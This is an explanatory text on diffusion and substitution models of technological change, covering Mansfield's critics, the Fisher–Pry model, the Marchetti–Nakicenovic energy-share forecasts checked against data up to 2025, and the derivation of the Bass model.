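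David shows that a logistic curve can arise without any imitation. If a new process cuts costs, the firms using it earn higher profits, which they can invest in more capacity. If their capacity grows by 15 per cent a year and that of the other firms by 5 per cent, the log-odds of the new process's share rise by 0.10 each year, and its share of output follows a logistic curve with k = 0.10. The growth rate still depends on how profitable the new process is, as in Mansfield's regression, so the regression cannot be used to distinguish imitation from growth through reinvested profits.

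In David's threshold model, firms know all about the innovation but differ in size. A large firm can spread the fixed cost of a machine over more output, so the machine pays there first. Smaller firms follow when the machine gets cheaper or better, or when wages rise. This would also explain why large firms tended to adopt early. But Mansfield found that the leaders with one innovation were often followers with another, and size alone doesn't easily explain this because a firm's size changes slowly. Testing whether contagion is real requires data on contacts between adopters, which sociologists had already collected in the 1950s for doctors prescribing a new drug.

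Metcalfe, who otherwise admires the study, doubts that the parameters stay constant while an innovation spreads. Suppliers learn to make better and cheaper machines as they sell more of them, and prices also depend on how fast suppliers can expand. Profitability and investment cost are therefore partly results of diffusion, although the regression treats them as fixed causes. The old technique may also improve, as sailing ships did when steam began to compete with them. Because these changes alter k, a process that is logistic at every moment can still trace a curve that is not logistic. Metcalfe therefore warns against inferring the process from the shape of the curve. Forecasts have the same problem, because an early growth rate reflects the machine's quality and price at that time.

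### Later applications

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues later studied the spread of numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal according to coded instructions, in *The Diffusion of a Major Manufacturing Innovation* (1971). Thirtle and Ruttan list further studies of these tools. Steven Globerman fitted the same model to Canadian data. Anthony Romeo compared American industries and found that the tools spread faster where there were more firms and the firms were closer in size, which suggests that competition speeds up adoption. Paul Stoneman criticized Romeo for using a small sample and for changing the equation to a multiplicative form without explaining why.

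Bela Gold and colleagues examined thirteen innovations in the United States and found so many special circumstances that they distrusted any universal model. They preferred to study how firms decide whether to adopt an innovation.

Unlike a curve fitted to early data, the regression can estimate k before diffusion begins. To use it for a new innovation, however, a forecaster would need the payback period of a machine that hardly anyone had bought and a constant for the industry. The constants for brewing and railroads differ by 0.30, which is more than the growth rate of the railroad innovation in the table. The regression gives no constant for industries outside the original four. According to Thirtle and Ruttan, later studies estimated new coefficients from their own data, which leaves open how well the 1961 equation would have predicted the diffusion of an innovation outside the original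 twelve.

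## Seventeen substitutions: the Fisher–Pry model

Ten years after Mansfield's study, John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric kept the logistic curve but left out the economic variables. *A simple substitution model of technological change* (1971) describes how one technology replaces another and measures the change by market share. Market share also reflects how much each firm uses a technique, which Mansfield's counts of firms did not.

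The model assumes that many new technologies compete with an older way of meeting the same need, as margarine competes with butter. It also assumes that a new technology that has won a few per cent of the market goes on to take all of it, and that the percentage growth rate of the new technology's share is proportional to the share the old one still holds. *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, by Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, points out that Fisher and Pry also assumed that the constant of proportionality does not change once a substitution has begun.

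### Two parameters instead of three

Let f be the new technology's share of the market, so that the old one has 1 − f. The third assumption is then

(1/f) df/dt = k(1 − f)

This is the logistic equation with K = 1. The two shares add up to 100 per cent, and the second assumption takes the new one all the way there, so the ceiling needs no estimating. Only the growth rate k and the date t0, when the new technology has half the market, remain. The log-odds form is

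ln[f/(1 − f)] = k(t − t0)

so a forecaster only has to extend a straight line.

Fisher and Pry wrote the curve with a hyperbolic tangent:

f = ½[1 + tanh α(t − t0)]

The function tanh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shape, so (1 + tanh x)/2 rises from 0 to 1. Since 1 + tanh x equals 2/(1 + e^(−2x)), the formula is the ordinary logistic with k = 2α. In the early years, when f is small, the share grows at a rate of 2α a year, so α is half the initial growth rate.

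The term "takeover time" comes from Fisher and Pry, who used it to put substitutions of very different speeds on one graph. The method, as Peterka (1978) sets it out in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, measures time from the halfway date in units of half a takeover time:

T = 2(t − t0)/(takeover time)

The log-odds become 2.197 × T, and since 2.197 is the natural logarithm of 9, the odds are 9 to the power T. Every substitution is at 10 per cent at T = −1, 50 per cent at T = 0 and 90 per cent at T = 1. Under the model, the points for all seventeen cases should lie on this one curve, and they lie very close to it.

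Part of the graph's impressive agreement comes from the rescaling. Each case has its own fitted midpoint and takeover time, so any set of S-curves would nearly agree at 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The cumulative normal curve, which Griliches had also considered, gives values close to the logistic's when rescaled in this way, with 74 per cent against 75 at T = 0.5 and 99.5 per cent against 98.8 at T = 2.

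### The seventeen cases

The takeover times and halfway years below are Fisher and Pry's, as Peterka lists them. The last column is the halfway year plus half the takeover time.

| New technology | Old technology | Takeover time (years) | Half the market | 90 per cent on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 1985 |
| Synthetic fibres | natural fibres | 58 | 1969 | 1998 |
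| Plastic | leather | 57 | 1957 | 1986 |
| Margarine | butter | 56 | 1957 | 1985 |
| Electric arc furnace (speciality steels) | open hearth | 47 | 1947 | 1971 |
| Water-based house paint | oil-based paint | 43 | 1967 | 1989 |
| Open-hearth steel | Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | 1928 |
| Sulphate turpentine | tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 | 1980 |
| Titanium dioxide pigment | lead and zinc pigments | 26 | 1949 | 1962 |
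| Plastic floors | hardwood floors | 25 | 1966 | 1979 |
| Plastic boat hulls | other hulls | 20 | 1966 | 1976 |
| Organic insecticides | inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 | 1956 |
| Synthetic tyre fibres | natural tyre fibres | 17.5 | 1948 | 1957 |
| Plastics in cars | metal in cars | 16 | 1981 | 1989 |
| Basic oxygen furnace | open hearth | 10.5 | 1968 | 1973 |
| Detergent (US) | soap | 8.75 | 1951 | 1955 |
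| Detergent (Japan) | soap | 8.25 | 1962 | 1966 |

The fits cover a wide range of speeds, and Peterka thought they were much more precise than economic models usually are. The worst outliers come from rubber, because the United States made a great effort to replace natural rubber during the Second World War. Peterka also stressed that market shares change more regularly than quantities. Total output rises and falls with the economy, which usually affects both competitors. Forecasting sales therefore also requires a separate forecast of the whole market.

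Most of Fisher and Pry's seventeen substitutions were still incomplete in 1971. On the fitted curves, only seven had reached 90 per cent by then, and completion of the other ten was a forecast. The curve for plastics in cars put their market share at only about 6 per cent in 1971, with the halfway point still ten years away.

More seriously, the sample includes only newcomers that were winning. The equation can also describe failures, since a negative k makes a small share shrink, and Peterka gives airships against aeroplanes as an example. But because the sample has no newcomers that reached 5 per cent and then stalled, it cannot show how often a newcomer that reaches 5 per cent goes on to 100 per cent.

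Hybrid corn supports the second assumption. Griliches estimated ceilings well below 100 per cent for the South, and a forecast of 100 per cent would have been more accurate. Margarine and cars are evidence against the assumption. The fitted curve gives margarine about 98 per cent of the market by 2010, but by then Americans were again eating more butter than margarine, and cars are still mostly metal by weight.

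### From open hearth to oxygen furnace

An open-hearth furnace melts iron and scrap in a shallow bath under a flame and takes many hours per batch. A basic oxygen furnace blows pure oxygen at molten iron and finishes a batch in under an hour. American mills first made steel this way in 1955, according to Steel Market Update (2019). The takeover time of 10.5 years corresponds to a growth rate of 0.42 a year. On the fitted curve, oxygen furnaces pass 10 per cent of the two processes' combined output in late 1962, 50 per cent in 1968 and 90 per cent in early 1973.

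The year 1973 is an out-of-sample check, because the paper appeared in 1971. Wright's *Crude Steel Production in 2015* (2016) gives the actual mix. In 1973, open hearths made 26 per cent of American steel, electric arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, made 18.4 per cent, and oxygen furnaces made the remaining 55.6 per cent. Oxygen furnaces therefore made 55.6/81.6, or 68 per cent, of the steel that came from either oxygen furnaces or open hearths, compared with the 89 per cent given by the curve.

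Steel output reached its all-time peak in 1973, so mills may have kept old furnaces running to fill orders, but the substitution remained slow after that. In 1991 oxygen furnaces made 60 per cent of American steel and open hearths 1.6 per cent. The log-odds had risen from 0.76 to 3.62 in 18 years, a growth rate of 0.16 a year, well under half the fitted rate. A straight line between these two points reaches 90 per cent in about 1982, nine years later than predicted.

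The forecast of the end point was right, though. The last American open hearth closed in 1991, after 36 years of competition. But Steel Market Update's *Steel Mills* (2014) puts open-hearth output in Russia and Ukraine at 10.65 million tons as late as 2013. Because the Soviet line was regular, Peterka had thought the model might also hold in planned economies. At the time, nothing in the line suggested that open hearths would remain in use there for so long.

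The steel case also depends on which processes count as competitors. Fisher and Pry matched the oxygen furnace against the open hearth and put electric furnaces in a separate pair, for speciality steels. Electric furnaces then spread to ordinary steel, overtook oxygen furnaces in 2002 and made 67 per cent of American steel in 2018. Wright's figures imply that oxygen-furnace output fell from about 84 million tons in 1973 to 32 million in 2015, even though the process had displaced the open hearth. A market like this needs a model with several competitors, such as the one energy analysts later built for coal, oil and gas.

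### Where a constant growth rate could come from

Fisher and Pry offered the third assumption as an empirical rule. Peterka tried to derive it from investment. Suppose that two processes make the same product and sell it at the same price p. The old one costs c₁ per unit and the new one c₂, and adding one unit of yearly output costs a in either case. If each producer puts all its profit into new capacity, its output P grows according to

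a dP/dt = P(p − c)

Dividing by aP gives a growth rate of (p − c₁)/a for the old process and (p − c₂)/a for the new one. Subtracting the first from the second removes the price, which nobody could have forecast anyway:

d/dt ln(P₂/P₁) = (c₁ − c₂)/a

The ratio P₂/P₁ is f/(1 − f), so the log-odds rise in a straight line with slope k = (c₁ − c₂)/a. If the new process saves 10 dollars a ton and a ton of yearly capacity costs 100 dollars, k is 0.1 and the takeover time is 44 years. David later described the same mechanism of reinvested profits, using growth rates instead of costs.

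The derivation helps show when the rate should change. One condition is that neither process receives money from outside. Peterka notes that no technology can start without it, so the earliest data always violate this condition. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that new energy sources usually gain share very fast at first, on what they call an "investment in faith", and slow down at about 2 or 3 per cent of the market, when they have to pay their own way. Natural gas tended to keep growing fast up to about 10 per cent, perhaps because it could use existing pipes. If no slowdown has appeared yet, Marchetti and Nakicenovic suspect that it is still to come, and they use a growth rate from earlier substitutions in the same system. That is sensible, because the first few per cent, the only data available for an early forecast, can give the wrong rate.

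Peterka's equation also requires that the old process shrink no faster than its equipment wears out. The open hearth's share falls at a rate of kf a year, which for steel is 21 per cent when the oxygen furnace has half the market and 38 per cent when it has 90 per cent. With steady total output, owners would have had to scrap many working furnaces to keep up with this rate. They probably had good reason to wait, because a paid-for furnace only has to cover its running costs, and the slow end of the steel substitution fits this explanation.

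The cost gap must also stay constant relative to the cost of capacity. Peterka thought this plausible once a technology is established, because experience lowers both. Like Metcalfe, Dattee and colleagues doubt that competing technologies stay the same for so long. In their simulation, a burst of improvement in the threatened technology delays its replacement.

Spinrad (1979), in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, argued that Peterka's equations follow from the investment practices of centrally planned economies and that market economies need a different model. He also wrote that the curves fit past experience very well, but that without a theoretical basis nobody could argue rigorously that future substitutions would follow them.

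### A forecast from two early shares

Because the ceiling is fixed, two shares are enough for a forecast. Suppose that a new technology has 5 per cent of its market in year 0 and 10 per cent in year 3. The odds are 5/95 and 10/90, and their logarithms are −2.944 and −2.197. The log-odds have risen by 0.747 in three years, so

k = 0.747/3 = 0.249 a year

The technology has half the market when the log-odds reach zero, which takes 2.944/0.249 = 11.8 years. The takeover time is 4.39/0.249 = 17.6 years. The share was 10 per cent in year 3, so it reaches 90 per cent in about year 21.

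Now suppose that the first share was really 6 per cent. Its log-odds are −2.752, so the rise over three years is only 0.554 and k falls to 0.185. The share reaches half in about year 15 and, with a takeover time of 24 years, 90 per cent in about year 27. If the first share was 4 per cent, it reaches half in about year 10 and 90 per cent in about year 16. An error of up to one percentage point either way in the first share, which may be an estimate from a trade survey, therefore puts the 90 per cent date anywhere from about year 16 to about year 27.

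Waiting for more data makes the forecast much more accurate. On the original curve the share in year 6 is 19 per cent. A forecaster who combines that figure with a mistaken 6 per cent for year 0 predicts that the technology will reach half the market in year 12.7, less than a year late. But a longer series doesn't remove the danger that k will change. If subsidies carried the technology from 5 to 10 per cent and k then halves, it reaches half the market in about year 21 instead of year 12.

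With more than two points, forecasters usually fit the line by ordinary least squares. *On a family of data-based transformed models useful in forecasting technological substitutions* objects that the observations form a time series and are not independent. A mill that runs an open hearth this year will probably run it next year, so a share above the line tends to be above it the next year too. Ten yearly shares therefore contain less information than ten independent measurements, and the usual standard errors understate the uncertainty in the slope.

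### Lower ceilings and slower endings

Some buyers may never switch. Makers of aircraft and heavy truck tyres still rely on natural rubber because it stands up better to heat and tearing, and some people prefer the taste of butter. These are closed market segments, and where they exist the new technology's share levels off below 100 per cent. In 1974 A. Wade Blackman, who applied the model to jet engines among other products, put the ceiling back into the equation:

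ln[f/(K − f)] = k(t − t0)

Here t0 is the date when the new technology's share reaches half of K. If K is 1, this is the Fisher–Pry model. The change is small, but it brings back the problem of estimating K, which Griliches had with the southern states. A forecaster can sometimes estimate K independently of the curve by listing the uses in which the new product cannot compete, but that list is based on today's product, which may improve.

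M. Nawaz Sharif and Kabir kept the ceiling of 100 per cent in 1976 and let the substitution slow down on the way there:

ln[f/(1 − f)] + σ/(1 − f) = c + kt

The constant c fixes the date, and σ is a delay coefficient between 0 and 1. With σ = 0 the equation is the Fisher–Pry model. Differentiating it shows that the delay multiplies the Fisher–Pry growth rate by (1 − f)/(1 − f + σf). If σ is 0.5, this factor is 0.97 at a share of 5 per cent, 0.67 at 50 per cent and 0.18 at 90 per cent. When σ is above 0, the curve is asymmetric and its inflection point comes earlier, between a third and a half of the market. *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution* (Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller, 1981) also produces asymmetric curves, by letting the strength of imitation change as the substitution proceeds.

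Both effects are nearly invisible in the early data. The first row below is the forecast from shares of 5 and 10 per cent, and the second corrects the first share to 6 per cent. The third and fourth rows use the original shares, the third with Blackman's equation and the fourth with Sharif and Kabir's.

| Model | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 12 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher–Pry | 5% | 10% | 19% | 51% | 88% |
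| Fisher–Pry, first share corrected | 6% | 10% | 16% | 37% | 72% |
| Ceiling of 50 per cent | 5% | 10% | 18% | 37% | 48% |
| Delay coefficient of 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 19% | 45% | 72% |

In year 6 the 50 per cent ceiling makes a difference of one percentage point, and the delay less than half a point. By year 20 the first and third forecasts are 40 points apart. The delayed curve reaches half the market only about a year later than the Fisher–Pry curve, but it doesn't reach 90 per cent until year 37. Steel looks more like the delayed curve than the symmetric one.

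The extra parameter therefore describes a finished substitution better but does not make an early forecast much more reliable, because the forecaster has to choose K or σ before there is enough data to estimate it. *Review of methods for forecasting the market penetration of new technologies*, a study for the US Department of Energy, compared the Fisher–Pry model with several others and judged the Mansfield–Blackman and Bass models the most applicable to new energy technologies. Neither of these two models assumes that the new technology takes the whole market.

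## World primary energy: logistic substitution among several sources

The Fisher–Pry model covers only two competing technologies, so it could not include the electric furnace, a third way of making steel that grew while oxygen furnaces were replacing open hearths. This problem is persistent in the market for primary energy, which is energy in the form people take from nature, such as wood, coal, crude oil, natural gas or nuclear heat. For most of the century before 1979, more than two of these sources had a large share of the world market.

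In the 1970s, Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), proposed that energy sources are technologies competing for a market. He and Nakicenovic then extended the logistic model to any number of competitors. They converted every source to tonnes of coal equivalent and, like Fisher and Pry, worked with shares of the total.

### Why two competitors are not enough

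In the Fisher–Pry model, the log-odds of each technology's share follow a straight line over time, so a share cannot rise and then fall. Coal's share of world energy did this, rising for decades as coal replaced wood and then falling as oil and gas replaced coal.

The shares also stop adding up to 100 per cent. Suppose that wood and coal each have about half of a made-up market in year 0, and that wood's log-odds fall by 0.05 a year while coal's rise by 0.05. By year 60, coal would have 95 per cent and wood the other 5. If oil starts with 1 per cent and its log-odds also rise by 0.05 a year, it has 17 per cent by year 60, and the total is 117 per cent.

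Marchetti and Nakicenovic solved this by letting one source at a time leave its straight line. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Turn the yearly quantities into shares, and list the sources in the order in which they appeared.
2. For each source, take the years in which it was clearly growing or declining, and fit the line ln[f/(1 − f)] = a + bt, usually by ordinary least squares. The slope b is positive for a growing source and negative for a declining one.
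3. Find the oldest source that is still gaining share. This is the saturating source.
4. For each later year, read the shares of all the other sources off their lines and give the saturating source whatever remains.
5. Calculate the log-odds of the saturating source, y, together with their slope y′ and the rate at which the slope changes, y″. After the peak, find the year in which the ratio y″/y′ is smallest.
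6. From that year on, let the source decline along a straight line that has the value and slope of y at that point. The next-oldest source becomes the saturating one, and the procedure returns to step 4.

The ratio in step 5, the curvature rule, is very large just after the peak because the slope is almost zero. It falls as the curve straightens out and rises again when a still newer source begins to take a noticeable share. The decline is therefore closest to logistic when the ratio is at its minimum. Marchetti and Nakicenovic derived the rule from substitutions they had examined and had no theoretical reason for it.

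The table continues the made-up market, with gas added. Gas has 1 per cent in year 60 and also grows at 0.05 a year.

| Year | Wood | Coal | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 11.9% | 80.8% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| 60 | 4.7% | 77.4% | 16.9% | 1.0% |
| 80 | 1.8% | 60.0% | 35.5% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 34.7% | 57.6% | 6.9% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 15.8% | 67.0% | 16.9% |
| 140 | 0.1% | 6.2% | 58.1% | 35.5% |

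Coal's share is the remainder at first and peaks at 81 per cent in about year 45. The ratio y″/y′ reaches its minimum in year 84, when coal has 55 per cent. Coal then declines along a line with a slope of −0.052, and oil's share is the remainder until its own decline begins.

This model has no ceiling to estimate, but its forecasts depend on when new sources arrive and how fast they grow, which are also hard to estimate. Oil peaks at 67 per cent only because of the timing and speed of gas's growth. In year 50 gas has 0.6 per cent of the market, too little to estimate its slope, and without gas, oil would keep rising towards 100 per cent. Marchetti and Nakicenovic acknowledged that their model cannot predict the arrival of a new source.

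### Three hundred examples and one test

Marchetti and Nakicenovic used 60 databases to produce about 300 examples, covering the world, single countries and parts of energy systems such as electricity generation, and reported a consistently good fit. The world series ran from 1860 to 1974. A new source needed about 100 years to go from 1 to 50 per cent of the world market, a growth rate of 4.6/100, or 0.046 a year. The rise was faster in smaller systems, taking about 50 years in France and about 25 for oil in West Germany. The largest shares of the world market held by any one source were between 60 and 70 per cent.

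Marchetti and Nakicenovic observed that wars and depressions changed the amount of energy people used but barely affected the regular shift in shares from one source to another.

The 300 examples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They overlap heavily because the authors analysed the same fuels for the same country with and without wood, or for a country and for the group of countries it belongs to. The report gives no measure of fit for comparing the model with others. The wood series was so smooth that the authors suspected that statisticians had guessed much of it.

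An out-of-sample test is more convincing. Marchetti and Nakicenovic refitted the world model using only data from 1900 to 1920, and the curves stayed close to the recorded shares for the next half century. The largest error was about 7 percentage points, for gas around 1970; gas had only 2 per cent of the market in 1920. Marchetti had obtained a similar result for the United States, where a curve fitted to data from before 1940 matched oil's share up to 1970 to within one per cent.

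The test was not quite a forecast, because the authors had already seen the whole record when they designed the curvature rule. It also covered fifty years in which no new source mattered. Still, few long-range models of the economy could have passed it, and it was reasonable to trust the curves for the next few decades on that basis.

### The forecasts and the record

Marchetti and Nakicenovic called their projections exploratory and knew that these contradicted most others of the time. They expected coal to be phased out fairly rapidly, natural gas to dominate over the next fifty years, and solar, geothermal and fusion energy to play a negligible role. They could not estimate a slope for nuclear power, which had about 2 per cent of the market in 1977. Existing and planned power stations implied a share of 5 to 10 per cent in 1990, but to allow for delays they assumed 6 per cent in 2000,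 with 10 per cent as a faster scenario.

In *Energy scenarios*, Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008) compared Marchetti's curves with the shares at the end of the twentieth century. The last column below adds the 2025 shares, calculated from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

| Source | Forecast for 2000 | Recorded, about 2000 | Recorded, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
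| Coal | 10% | 25% | 27.7% |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 33.5% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 25.1% |
| Nuclear | 6% (10% in the faster scenario) | at most about 7% | 5.2% |

The nuclear figure for 2000 is inferred from the roughly 13 per cent of energy that did not come from coal, oil or gas, of which hydropower supplied about 6 percentage points. The 2025 figures also include hydropower and modern renewables, which the 1979 model left out. Without them, coal's share in 2025 would be 30 per cent and gas's 27 per cent, so the change in accounting does not explain the errors.

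The forecast failed most clearly for gas. According to Vaclav Smil's chapter *The Pace of Energy Transitions*, gas took seventy years, from 1900 to 1970, to rise from 1 to 20 per cent of world energy. That is a logistic growth rate of 0.046 a year, the same rate Marchetti and Nakicenovic found for the system. At that rate, gas would have reached 50 per cent in 2000. Instead, its share rose by only 5 percentage points in the 55 years after 1970.

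Under the logistic substitution model, coal's share of world primary energy should have fallen from about 27 per cent in 1973 to 10 per cent in 2000 and 3 or 4 per cent in 2025. It did fall to just under 24 per cent by 2000, but then rose again. China's industrialization, which had no counterpart in the smooth world curves, made coal the largest contributor to growth in energy supply between 1996 and 2005. China burned 56 per cent of the world's coal in 2025.

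Nuclear power's share in 2000 was close to the cautious scenario, but the scenario's figure came from construction plans and a guess about delays. The logistic line through 2 per cent in 1977 and 6 per cent in 2000 reaches 18 per cent in 2025, more than three times the actual share.

The solar forecast came closer. Solar panels generated 8.7 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, and electricity generation amounted to 19 per cent of energy supply, so solar supplied about 1.7 per cent of the total. Its share would be about 4 per cent if its output were counted as the fuel that power stations would have burned instead. Output was growing by 30 per cent a year, so solar's share may not stay "negligible" until the fifty-year forecast period ends in 2029. This forecast also owed little to the fitted lines, since Marchetti and Nakicenovic called their curve for solar and fusion energy "completely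 hypothetical" and gave it the growth rate they had assumed for nuclear power.

Some of the national forecasts were further off. Oil was supposed to have almost disappeared from the energy supplies of West Germany, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands by 2000, and the forecasters wondered what cars would run on. In 2025 oil still supplied 42 per cent of Germany's energy and between 43 and 54 per cent in the other three countries.

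French nuclear power did better, rising from 1 per cent of the country's energy in 1970 to 47 per cent in 2025. That rise took close to the 50 years that Marchetti and Nakicenovic gave for a French substitution. But the path was not logistic. Power stations already under construction were enough to bring the share to 14 per cent by 1981, when a 50-year logistic curve would have been at 3 per cent.

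### What the slopes depend on

The lines might have held if their slopes could not change, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic thought this was nearly true. They did not think the 1973 oil price rise was enough to change them. Earlier price changes had not altered the rates of substitution, probably because the prices of competing fuels soon adjusted.

Peterka (1977), in an earlier version of *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, gave a reason to doubt this. The argument from reinvested profits, which gives two competing processes a straight line, also works for any number of sources. The output of source i again grows at a rate of (p − cᵢ)/a, where p is the common price, cᵢ the source's cost per unit and a the cost of a unit of capacity. The whole market grows at (p − c̄)/a, where c̄ is the average cost, weighted by market share. Subtracting one from the other removes the price:

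(1/fᵢ) dfᵢ/dt = (c̄ − cᵢ)/a

A source gains share as long as it is cheaper than the market average. Coal is cheaper than wood, so it gains share while wood dominates. Oil is cheaper still, and once enough of it has entered the market, the average cost falls below the cost of coal and coal's share begins to shrink. One equation produces the rise, the peak and the decline, without a curvature rule. Peterka regarded Marchetti's procedure as a good approximation to this more general law.

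The equation also implies that the logarithm of the ratio between any two shares follows a straight line over time. The world data for wood, coal, oil and gas fitted this well. The line for oil against gas was horizontal, as if the two were equally competitive, so gas would never overtake oil. Marchetti and Nakicenovic, using largely the same history, expected gas to have twice oil's share by 2000. Both models described the past well, so a planner in 1979 could not have chosen between them by their fit. Oil supplied a third more energy than gas in 2025, which is closer to Peterka's line.

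Coal is harder to explain with Peterka's model. Its ratio to oil had been falling for a century, but rose from about 0.56 in 1973 to 0.83 in 2025. In the model, this can happen only if the cost advantage of oil changes, which is plausible for the 1970s. The Energy Institute puts the 1980 price of crude oil at ten times its level at the start of the 1970s, after inflation. World oil consumption had grown by 7.8 per cent a year before 1973. It then grew by 2.2 per cent a year until 1979, fell, and took ten years to return to its 1979 level. Coal, gas and nuclear power made up part of the shortfall.

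The slopes had probably stayed steady only because relative costs had, so a forecaster who wanted to extend them needed to forecast costs.

Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, added that buyers keep adopting less favoured technologies alongside favoured ones, which a strictly deterministic rule does not allow. New coal-fired power stations are a good example.

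### The flattening

H. B. Stewart pointed out in a 1989 book, *Recollecting the Future*, that the energy shares had stopped following their fitted logistic lines. Smil made the case more fully in 2000. According to Devezas and colleagues, he argued that many forces had reshaped the energy system after 1973 and that largely stable shares had replaced substitution. The forces he named were the resurgence of coal, the stagnation of nuclear power, the end of Japan's boom, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's rising efficiency.

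Smil accepted that energy transitions are slow. *The Pace of Energy Transitions* attributes this to the enormous infrastructure a new source needs and the expense of abandoning the old one. The oil industry's wells, pipelines, tankers and refineries alone had cost well over 5 trillion dollars. This explains why shares change slowly, but it does not require them to keep changing in the same direction.

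Marchetti's defence, in the 1979 report, was that the system absorbs every perturbation "elastically" and returns to its trend. He later compared energy sources to species competing for a biological niche, and held that the system was mostly "more of the same". According to Modis's *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024), supporters of the logistic model generally expected the deviations to disappear soon, and IIASA published the model unchanged as late as 2002.

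The defence had some basis in 1985, because the shares had returned to their lines after both world wars. But it set no limit on how long a deviation could last before it counted against the model. The flat period has now lasted about forty years. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* puts the fossil-fuel share at 91 per cent in 1986 and 86.2 per cent in 2025.

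### Regrouping the competitors

Other analysts kept the logistic model but changed the list of competitors. Devezas and colleagues combined oil and gas, which are found in similar places and often produced by the same companies with similar techniques. This made the pattern more regular up to the mid-1970s. To explain the flat years, they added energy efficiency as a competitor. If the world produces 1.5 times as much output per unit of energy as in the base year, a fuel with 45 per cent of actual supply is counted as 30 per cent, and its other 15 points go to efficiency.

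Efficiency did reduce the demand for fuel, as world output per unit of energy rose by about 45 per cent between 1970 and 2000. But the method itself produces much of the decline in adjusted shares that it is supposed to explain. Devezas and colleagues fitted their curves to past data together with official projections to 2020, which assumed nearly constant fuel shares and a 2 per cent yearly gain in output per unit of energy. Under those assumptions the adjusted share of every fuel falls by about 2 per cent a year, whether or not the fuels compete. The actual gain was also smaller than assumed. Over the past decade the world economy grew by 2.7 per cent a year and energy supply by 1.4 per cent, so output per unit of energy rose by about 1.3 per cent a year.

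Modis concluded that Marchetti's picture was "unquestionably no longer valid" and traced the first deviations of coal and gas to the mid-1960s. Modis proposed treating oil and coal as a single competitor, because both pollute heavily and one tended to gain when the other lost. The other competitors were gas, nuclear power, hydropower and the remaining renewables. Four of the five then followed roughly straight lines from 1965, and nuclear power did so from 2012.

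The two regroupings contradict each other, since one puts oil with gas and the other puts it with coal. Six sources can be sorted into groups in 203 ways. Most of these make little sense, but finding one that gives straight lines after the original grouping has failed is weak evidence for a law of substitution. Combining two fuels whose shares move in opposite directions also produces a smoother curve. Modis also started the data in the decade when the old model began to fail, and assigned the remainder to renewables, the newest source, whereas Marchetti and Nakicenovic assigned it to the oldest source still growing.

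This is a refit, but it could still be a good model. Checking its forecasts against later years would test that. Modis used data up to 2020 and forecast each source in exajoules (EJ, a billion billion joules) by combining the shares with a logistic forecast of total energy use. Modis took error margins for the total from published tables for logistic fits, but could not reliably quantify the uncertainty of the shares and so gave none for individual sources. The fossil fuel forecasts can be compared directly with 2025 data, but statisticians have since changed how they count nuclear power, hydropower and renewables.

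| Fuel | Forecast for 2025 (EJ) | Recorded (EJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 175 | 201 |
| Coal | 157 | 166 |
| Coal and oil together | 332 | 367 |
| Natural gas | 160 | 151 |
| All fossil fuels | 492 | 518 |

Coal and oil together were 35 EJ above the forecast after only five years. Part of the oil error probably comes from the pandemic, which depressed consumption in 2020, the last year of the data. The forecast for renewables was more accurate. Modis expected solar power to overtake wind after 2024, with 43 per cent of the renewables group in 2025 against wind's 41. Solar did overtake wind in 2025, supplying 8.7 per cent of the world's electricity against wind's 8.4.

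The solar forecast extended a growth trend that was already strong in 2020. The coal and oil forecast requires their combined use to fall from 367 EJ in 2025 to 319 EJ in 2030 and 233 EJ in 2050, but in 2025 it rose by 2.6 EJ.

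## Colour television and other household durables: the Bass model

The logistic equation cannot account for a technology's first user. Griliches, Mansfield, and Fisher and Pry could accept this limitation because they fitted their curves to technologies already in use, but a maker of household appliances has to plan production from the first year of sales.

Frank Bass, who taught marketing at Purdue University, avoided the problem by adding a constant to the hazard rate. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), he fitted the resulting curve to eleven household goods and used it to forecast colour television sales. (The journal misprinted the title, which should have read "A New Product Growth Model for Consumer Durables".) The model covers only first purchases, so the data should exclude replacements, such as a new iron bought when the old one breaks, but sales figures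 rarely separate the two.

### From the hazard rate to the curve

Let m be the market potential, the number of households that will eventually buy, and let F now be the share of those households that have already bought. Bass assumed that the hazard rate is

(dF/dt)/(1 − F) = p + qF

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of the hazard rate that does not depend on earlier buyers. The other part is the coefficient of imitation, q, multiplied by the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.38, the hazard rate is 3 per cent a year at launch, 22 per cent when half the buyers have bought and nearly 41 per cent at the end. The model becomes Mansfield's logistic when p = 0. If q = 0, the hazard rate is constant and sales fall from the first day.

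To get the curve, put everything that contains F on one side and split the fraction in two:

[q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)] dF = (p + q) dt

Integrating, with F = 0 at launch, gives

(p + qF)/(1 − F) = p e^((p+q)t)

and solving for F gives the Bass curve:

F = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

Sales per year are m(p + qF)(1 − F). As a function of F this is a parabola that is zero at F = 1 and at F = −p/q, so its top lies halfway between them, at F = (q − p)/2q. There p + qF equals (p + q)/2 and 1 − F equals (p + q)/2q, and their product times m gives the peak sales:

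m(p + q)²/4q

The ratio of the same two terms is q. Putting it into the integrated equation gives q = p e^((p+q)t), so the peak comes at

t = ln(q/p)/(p + q)

Unlike a logistic curve, a Bass curve has its inflection point before half the ceiling, although only slightly before it when p is small.

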